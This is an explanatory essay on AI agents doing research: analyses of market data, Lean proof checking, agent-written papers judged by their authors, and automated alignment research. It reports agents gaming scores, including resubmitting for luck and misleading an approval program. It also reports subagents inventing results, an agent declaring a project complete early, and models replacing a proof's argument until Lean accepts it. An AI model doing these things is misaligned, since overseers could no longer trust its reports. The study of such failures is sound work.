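After this first stage, two AI reviewers, one running on each model, criticised every report, and the agents revised their work. The spread in their results barely changed, growing from 2.43 to 2.69 points for market efficiency and from 5.28 to 5.56 for the realised spread, and moving by 1% or less for the other four questions. The agents did respond to the comments, and 42% of them switched to a different measure, but their results moved in no common direction. The reviews may still have improved individual reports without making them more alike.

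Each agent then received the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest, and could revise its own again. This had much larger effects:

| | Interquartile range after review | After seeing the top five reports |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.96 |
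| Price impact | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Agreement on price impact rose sharply. Four of the top five reports measured how far individual trades move the price. Of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative, the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to the measure in those four reports, and none of the 84 agents already using that measure abandoned it. The agents may have switched because they found the argument for the majority's measure convincing.

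The volume results are harder to explain that way. Two of the top reports used dollars, two used shares and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Seventeen switched to counting trades. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure, yet the interquartile range was the same as before. If the agents had weighed the arguments, one would expect them to move towards the better measure or keep the one they had.

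Gao and Xiao infer from the pattern of switching that the agents copied the reports without judging whether the change made sense. The evidence for this is good for trading volume and weaker for price impact. A more direct test would put a known mistake in a highly rated report and count how many agents adopted it.

Copying could also increase disagreement. Of the 87 agents that had measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio after seeing it in the top reports. Some kept the sign of the deviation from an efficient market, and others used only its size. Those two versions gave trends of about +5.5% and almost zero, so the spread widened.

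### Listing the choices instead

Running 150 agents to find that "volume" has two meanings is wasteful because most of them repeat one another's work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) therefore had one agent list the defensible choices in a published study. A second agent removed the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result, a third ran the remaining combinations, and another checked the code. They applied this method to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and obtained 1,755 estimates.

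For nine of the ten papers, most of the combinations produced a main result with the same sign as the published one. Fewer combinations produced a result that was also statistically significant, and for two papers none did. In one paper, the result held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The authors had claimed that this choice didn't matter. In all, five papers explicitly made a claim like this, or reported a reassuring diagnostic, that their own data didn't support.

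The data in the replication package limit a list like this. For one paper, though, the team rebuilt the outcome from public records, so they could test choices that were already built into the processed data.

The verdicts also depended on which model drew up the list. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Among the choices that appeared in both lists, the two models agreed on the validity of 74% of those about statistical estimation, but only 60% of those about what to measure and whom to include. For one paper, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control for different trends in the groups being compared. It found that the result held in 46% of analyses, compared with 10% when every analysis included that control. Neither figure is necessarily right, but an agent can't report that a result depends on a choice it didn't consider.

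### Agreement as evidence

When analysts disagree, someone can compare their files and find the choice they made differently, so a reader knows what to ask about. The disagreement doesn't show who is right, or even that anyone is wrong, as with dollars and shares.

Agreement among agents is harder to interpret. As a check on their first experiment, Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The interquartile range was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. Someone who saw only the Codex results might think the question had a clear answer, but most Claude agents gave the opposite one.

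Analysts can also agree because they all skip the same check. To measure the realised spread or the impact of a trade, an agent has to work out whether the buyer or the seller initiated each trade, and the usual methods do this poorly for a fund that trades as fast as SPY. None of the 150 agents tested how accurate its classification was. People did something similar in the schooling study. The table of laws listed Ohio's school-leaving age as 18 in every year except 1944, where it listed 8, probably because of a typing error. Six of the seven rebuilds kept the 8. Several of the economists had noticed it but thought changing it might break the instructions.

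A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 datasets contain a construction error, that each checker misses 40% of the errors, and that no checker ever flags a sound dataset. If the checkers err independently, the chance that five of them all miss the same error is

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

so about two flawed datasets pass all five. Now suppose instead that 30% of the errors are of a kind that none of these checkers ever notices, because they share a habit. Each checker misses one in seven of the other errors, again independently, so its overall miss rate is still 40%:

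0.30 + 0.70 × 1/7 = 0.40

But the chance that all five miss an error is now

0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)⁵ ≈ 0.30

| Checkers, all of which approve | Flawed datasets that pass if errors are independent | Flawed datasets that pass with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 32 | 63 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 60 |

After one approval, 80 of the 880 approved datasets are flawed, or about 9%. Five approvals from independent checkers cut this to 0.3%. If the checkers share a blind spot, five approvals cut it only to 7%, and fifteen more make almost no difference. Testing each checker separately wouldn't reveal the blind spot, because each misses 40% of errors in both cases. Finding it requires testing the checkers on the same known errors and counting how often they miss the same ones.

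These numbers are invented, and the market data can't supply real ones because nobody has an answer key for that data. The size of the blind spot that real models share is therefore unknown. There is some reason to worry, since Kim and colleagues found that different AI models repeated one another's criticisms of a paper far more often than human referees did.

Adding checkers from a second company would help if they missed different errors. In the example, suppose a second group of five also never notices 30% of errors, but which ones it misses is independent of which ones the first group misses. About 9% of errors would then escape both groups, leaving 18 flawed datasets instead of 60. Models trained on much of the same text probably miss more of the same errors than that. The checkers also have to work separately, because Gao and Xiao found that agents in trial runs without sealed environments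 located and copied one another's results.

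## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

AI agents that share a habit can all approve the same mistake. A *proof assistant* is a program that instead accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. A proof that passes is the strongest formal output research can produce, but someone still has to check that the statement it proves is the intended one.

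### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A piece of mathematics in Lean consists of definitions, a formal statement and a proof. Mathlib, its main public library, defines a number n as even if n = r + r for some r. With that definition, a user can state and prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
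  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨l, hl⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + l, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and both are even, then a + b is even. The rest is the proof. It writes a as k + k and b as l + l, then uses k + l as the number that gives a + b when doubled. The tool `omega` does the remaining arithmetic.

Lean turns these lines into a fully explicit proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. The kernel would reject a wrong step even if a bug in `omega` produced it, so nobody has to trust `omega` or the person or AI system that wrote the lines.

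A proof that succeeds after 4,000 failed attempts is also as valid as one that succeeds the first time. By contrast, when The AI Scientist v2 chose the version of its method with the best test score, that score was partly luck.

Readers still have to trust that the kernel has no bugs, although it is short enough for other people to write their own versions and compare the results. A proof can also contain `sorry`, a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof, or add axioms, which Lean takes as true. A single command lists everything a proof assumes. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a library of formal statements of famous problems, accepts only proofs that avoid `sorry` and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and the third lets it pick an element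 from any non-empty collection.

What a theorem states also depends on its definitions. If somebody had defined "even" as n = r + r + r, the kernel would have accepted a theorem about multiples of three under the same name.

### True theorems that say the wrong thing

*Statement fidelity* is whether a formal statement says what the informal claim it stands for means. The kernel can't judge this because it never sees the informal claim. It will accept this theorem, for example:

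```
theorem all_rich (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 1000 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

According to the theorem, every natural number below 0 equals 1,000. No natural number is below 0, so the theorem is true but applies to nothing. The problem is obvious here, but in a theorem with a dozen technical conditions, two of them might contradict each other without anyone noticing. One safeguard is to prove that at least one object meets all the conditions. The kernel can check that proof too.

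Ordinary symbols can also mislead. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose somebody records wages as natural numbers and defines a worker's gain from a course as pay afterwards minus pay before. A worker whose pay falls from 20 to 17 then has a gain of 0, and Lean would accept a proof that no worker's gain is negative, whatever the wages were. If the wages were integers, which include negative numbers, the gain would be −3 and the statement would be false.

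Checking software sometimes can't enforce part of a claim. Lean's *A conjecture of Erdős, supersingular primes and short character sums* presents a published theorem that holds for every k above some threshold, which the original requires to be "effectively computable". According to a note on the page, the threshold's definition should in principle avoid the axiom of choice for this reason, but the checking program, Comparator, can't currently enforce this. A proof could therefore pass by showing only that a threshold exists, without giving a way to compute it.

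### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered across his papers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who work on these problems with AI, trace the main catalogue to a website that Thomas Bloom launched in 2023. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

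Problem 124 starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each base has a list of its powers, and the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once.

Erdős asked two versions of this question. In one, each list starts with 1, which is the base to the power 0. In the other, each list starts with the base itself or a higher power.

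| | Version with the ones | Version without them |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of 3 | 1, 3, 9, 27, … | 3, 9, 27, … |
| Powers of 4 | 1, 4, 16, 64, … | 4, 16, 64, … |
| Powers of 7 | 1, 7, 49, … | 7, 49, … |
| Making 5 | 4 + 1 | Impossible |
| Making 8 | 7 + 1 | Impossible |

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle wrote a Lean proof of the version with the ones. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key condition, so the problem followed from a known result, Brown's criterion.

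That criterion applies to a sorted list that starts with 1. If each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, every natural number is a sum of entries from the list. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the combined list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. The entries before 16 add up to 26, so 16 is well below the limit of 27.

A short calculation shows that this always works. Take any entry x. For a base d, the powers below x are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last one before some power dᵃ that is at least x. Their sum is

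(dᵃ − 1) / (d − 1) ≥ (x − 1) / (d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So no entry can exceed the limit. Without the ones, the sum loses 1 for each base, and the argument fails. The harder version also needs the bases to have no common factor. If they were all even, for example, every sum would be even.

Mathematicians noticed the difference on the day the news reached the Lean community's forum, in a thread called *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct. Bloom replied that Aristotle had proved a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. But Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder version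 in a 1996 paper, and the proof did not appear to address that version. Bloom also admitted that he had never seriously tried to solve the problem.

The Lean statement was a reasonable translation. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run Aristotle on the problem, believed it was faithful to the wording on Bloom's site, and Bloom agreed that it matched at least one of Erdős's texts. The discrepancy was between two texts by Erdős. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder question in mind in 1997 and miswritten it. He also noted that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a public collection of formal conjectures, now lists the two versions separately and marks the easier one as solved.

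AI systems that work through whole collections of problems will run into such cases disproportionately often. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are much easier than intended. A system that proves 80% of those and 2% of the others will produce 40 proofs of misstated problems and 19 of correctly stated ones. About two-thirds of its proofs would be of misstated problems, even though 95% of the statements were correct. This is why the most surprising successes need the closest checking.

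### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching a point where the equations stop working. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved that blow-up is possible. It published a paper and a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours to find the solution, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it.

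That day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found that by 20 September nobody outside OpenAI had announced an independent audit that compiled the proof, checked its axioms and confirmed that its statements matched Clay's.

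According to OpenAI's notes on the Lean files, the files prove alternatives C and D in Clay's description of the problem, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Proving either would settle the prize question. But the proofs don't show whether a fluid can blow up when no force acts on it, though many readers may have assumed they do.

*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) looks for a route to blow-up without a force, and it shows how little a Lean check can cover. Its Lean library contains no Navier–Stokes equations. The verified theorems concern sequences and functions of real numbers, and their connection to fluids is only assumed. The paper states this openly, but a reader who knew only that its theorems had passed Lean could easily think Lean had verified a result about fluids.

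The written proof can also be wrong even when the formal statement matches the paper's theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the two use different arguments in places. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result.

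The difference comes from two infinite sums over pairs of whole numbers. At a distance r from zero, the terms are about 1/r³ in the paper and 1/r⁴ in the Lean code. The number of pairs at that distance grows roughly in proportion to r, so the paper's sum behaves like

r × 1/r³ = 1/r²

added up over all r, which is finite. The paper's stronger claim therefore looks plausible, but Lean hasn't checked it. In another place, both a bound on the effect of pressure and the method of proving it differ.

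Bastounis and colleagues use a simpler example to show why the Lean proof can't settle whether the paper is wrong, though they don't claim that it is. The function x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the function as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 this expression equals −1, while the function equals 1. The model instead used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

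This can happen because the usual test of success is whether Lean accepts the proof. An AI system that keeps revising a proof until Lean accepts it can pass this test without preserving the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can pass only by replacing it.

GPT-6 Astra also helped find the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, spending about three minutes on each of the two passages. But Bastounis and colleagues had already told the model that they were concerned about these passages. They checked its answers themselves, but didn't measure how often it would report a mismatch in a faithful translation.

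They also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve that problem in every case. This rules out a translation method that works for every text, but a mathematician can still compare one short theorem with one formal statement.

OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, one of the critics, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. A later paper on a related equation, *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), avoids the confusion by stating that its Lean proof follows the written proof at some steps and differs at others.

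### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November.

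OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and clarifying the conditions of some theorems. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

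A kernel would have rejected the faulty step if someone had translated it faithfully. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

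Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help people judge how good the model is. This wouldn't affect the validity of a theorem that Lean has checked, but it matters for manuscripts without such a check. A model that attempts 4,000 problems will probably produce some convincing but wrong proofs, and without a kernel to check them, people may mistake those for successes.

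A correct proof may also be of little interest. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI slop. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he read cited other people's work better.

OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It released the model's output for two, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. OpenAI is keeping that proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Even if it were public, checking it in Lean would require a suitable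 formal statement. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes its Yang–Mills statement as incomplete and not a valid target for a proof.

### The older dispute over formal proofs

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work. They thought a formal proof that a computer program is correct deserved little confidence, because it is too long and dull to go through this process. They also pointed out that somebody has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and that no formal proof can cover this step.

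The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that whether a theorem follows from the axioms shouldn't be decided by election. Later experience mostly supports him. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees were still only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

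The Navier–Stokes proof is further evidence against De Millo and his co-authors. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. But De Millo and his co-authors' argument about specifications has held up well. Lean could confirm that Aristotle's proof was valid, but establishing which question the proof answered required Bloom's knowledge of Erdős's papers.

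James Fetzer raised a different objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). He argued that a proof can show that an abstract program meets its specification, but not how a physical computer will behave. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal. Defenders of verification said they had never promised certainty about machines, and that a proof about a good model of a machine could still prevent many errors.

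Tests of compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, later gave both sides some support. In "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to several compilers. They found many errors in the stages of ordinary compilers that improve the code, but none in the corresponding part of CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. That proof was correct for CompCert's formal model of the processor, but the model left out a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert still produced some faulty instructions.

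In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians want to understand why theorems are true, and that a long list of correct answers wouldn't satisfy them. The Navier–Stokes paper has disappointed people for this reason. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". This criticism is fair, but it isn't a reason to doubt the theorem. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true has to understand its statement, but not its proof.

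### What a kernel could check in a dataset

Formal methods could have caught the payroll error. A programmer could specify that every person on the participant list appears exactly once in the final file. The merge dropped the unemployed worker, so no valid proof could show that the code met this specification.

But if the specification covered only people with payroll records, Lean would accept a proof that the merge was correct, as FabScore would accept a paper that described the merge accurately. Someone would still have to read the specification and notice that it left out people without payroll records. Reading it is much quicker than checking all the code, just as reading a theorem is quicker than following a proof as long as the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper.

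| What needs checking | Mathematical proof | Payroll study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each step follows | The kernel | The kernel, if somebody has formalised the code and its specification |
| Whether the statement is the intended one | A person who knows the problem | A person who knows whom the study is about |
| Whether the starting point is right | Axioms that most mathematicians accept | Records that someone must compare with the workers' actual pay |

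The last row shows the biggest difference between the two. Lean proofs generally start from the same three axioms, which mathematicians have studied for decades, whereas every dataset starts from its own records. A kernel has no access to the people or events those records describe, so it could not have shown whether the scientists in the MIT student's paper existed, and neither could a complete log.

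## Agent research judged by authors and by withheld tests

Thomas Bloom could say which of Erdős's questions a Lean proof had answered because he knew Erdős's papers. For most research questions, only the people who have worked on them have that kind of knowledge. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recruited such people as judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' own authors graded what the agents wrote.

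### Two unpublished questions

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The Personas paper asks whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can split its personality into traits that people can measure and adjust separately. The TabPFN paper concerns models that predict from a table of examples without further training. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a fall without the correct answers for the new data, and that stays silent when the data change without reducing accuracy.

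Claude Opus 4.8, running in the agent software OpenClaw, worked on each question. It had $3,000 for model calls, further credit for computing, and web access. Kirgis and colleagues gave it five days, which they extended to six. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF.

The agents did all the engineering for the research. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

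The authors rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject"), and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject").

### What the authors saw in the papers

Many of their objections concerned data, baselines and experimental design. Africa thought the Personas agent had hand-picked the five traits it studied (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the agent's results didn't extend to a set of ten. The agent measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. But it had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a model that had only picked up vocabulary could appear to have changed its personality.

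The paper's own comparison also weakened the case for its method. When the agent gave both techniques equal capacity, changing a model's weights worked no better than activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. Africa wanted a further control, a model trained on ordinary instructions, to help separate the effect of a trait from that of training in general.

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". Most of the tests used artificial changes to the data. On data that had changed naturally, the alarm's AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The agent also wrote its own version of D3M, an existing method it used as a baseline, although the original code was public. If that version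 was worse than the original, the comparison would make the agent's alarm look better than it was.

Africa and Nguyen could see these faults because the papers reported them. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that either agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. Africa and Nguyen therefore had an easier task than someone checking a paper whose success rate comes from a random number generator.

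Even so, Nguyen couldn't tell which alarm had produced one of the main tables, because the text described one procedure and the appendix another. He seems to have worked from the paper alone, since he only presumed that some of its details came from the code. He could probably have found out from the code or logs.

### What prior work let them notice

Nguyen recognised the proposed alarm as either an existing method by Guillory and colleagues or part of one by Pouget and colleagues, depending on which description was right. He also knew from his own research that the internal signals the agent had tested don't work. He could therefore accept the individual negative results and still reject the sweeping conclusion. A reader new to the field might have accepted or rejected both.

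Africa's experience mattered most in judging a negative result. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without giving seriously harmful ones. Africa thought this might be a significant finding. But he also knew that the harmful behaviour is hard to produce at all, and suspected that it was absent largely because the agent's datasets were small and partly handwritten. It would take another experiment to tell whether the result was a discovery or a product of how the agent built its data.

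Some faults were visible without this background. The AI reviewer that saw only the PDF also objected to the "hand-picked" traits and asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity rather than topic. It pointed out that six failed signals don't prove that every signal fails, and it criticised the home-made baselines. But it mixed these points with many minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject", while the authors judged the work much more harshly.

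Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewer's accuracy is unknown, because it rejected every draft and had no good paper to accept. The authors' accuracy as graders is also unknown, because they graded no sound paper under the same conditions, so the study gives no false positive rate for either.

Working on a question can also make a judge prefer one way of answering it. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he wouldn't include in a real review. A judge with such a preference might mark down an agent that found a different but equally good approach.

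### Five failures in the logs

The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to its essay in AI as Normal Technology. The logs showed how the weak designs came about, and Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After the first gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring, five hours in. Both agents also discarded promising ideas after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.

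The agents didn't respond creatively to criticism of their designs. When reviewers questioned the basis of an experiment, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed their claims, where a researcher might have collected better data or devised a stronger test. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject".

The agents also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new one in the more than 100 hours that remained. Instead, it argued that the alarm it had been asked for couldn't exist. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report failure.

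The other two failures had less to do with research design. The agents managed their resources badly. They spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents also lost track of instructions. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, and one never used the paid review it had been told to get.

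Africa and Nguyen could see from the papers that the data were inadequate, but not that the agents had enough time and money to get better data, or that an AI reviewer had already warned the agents. The logs also contained five cases in which a subagent, a helper given part of the work by the main agent, invented or misreported results. The main agent caught all five, so none appeared in the papers. Rejecting the papers didn't require any of this information, but it would matter to someone trying to improve the agents.

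To check that OpenClaw or Claude wasn't the main problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving little for testing the best one properly. It did find and use a dataset that had changed naturally, which the first agent did only at the end. Kirgis and colleagues judged that its paper again had underpowered experiments and no new contribution, but they report no scores from the original authors for this run.

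Two research questions are too few to show how often agents fail. Africa and Nguyen knew they were grading an agent's work, and both are co-authors of the evaluation. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and says this could have influenced how it designed the evaluation and read the logs. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early idea. The specific faults in the data and baselines are easier to check than these explanations and don't depend on who wrote the papers.

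### Scoring methods by their results

An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used test scores instead of anyone's judgment to evaluate agents' ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. An agent proposed a training method, built the training data and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model and returned its scores. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

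Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks that counted towards the score. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which rewards methods that improve all of them. For example, a method that closes 50%, 50% and 4% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 35%, but its geometric mean is

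(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.04)^(1/3) ≈ 22%

If any benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted and saw their scores, but never saw the test questions. Each behaviour also had a secret benchmark, stored in files the agents had no permission to read.

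| Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed by the best method | What the secret benchmark used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that reward deceiving |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | A new kind of disguise |
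| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark already in use |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | False premises and repeated pressure |

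The percentages come from the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. On the withheld benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The improvements also mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents situations to provoke the behaviour over several turns.

The percentages are probably a little high, because each is the best of many noisy measurements. The secret benchmarks and Petri guard against this, since a lucky score on one test shouldn't carry over to another.

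### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. Each researcher spent up to eight hours on an idea, and the team then implemented it and tested it the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the behaviours, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero.

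The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The human researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and learned from the scores. For six of the seven behaviours, the agents needed hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea. The researchers would presumably have done better if they could also have tested and revised their plans. The result is good evidence that a cheap, fast search with a clear score works well, but weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas.

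Agents that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as agents that chose their own. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an earlier Anthropic project, also reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem with a measurable result.

### Attempts to game the score

A monitor that read the agents' records after each run found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten methods used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating.

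Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The monitor may have missed other cases, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Besides scoring the methods, the study used a language model to screen each method's code before any training. The model rejected code that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another check compared the code with the agent's written description. These checks tested whether a method broke the rules, which is much easier to decide than whether it is a good idea.

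### When a good score is enough

Testing the outcome can replace inspecting the method if the target is well defined and the test is withheld and soundly built. Nobody then needs to examine how an agent collected and filtered its training examples, because a badly built training set should produce a model that scores badly.

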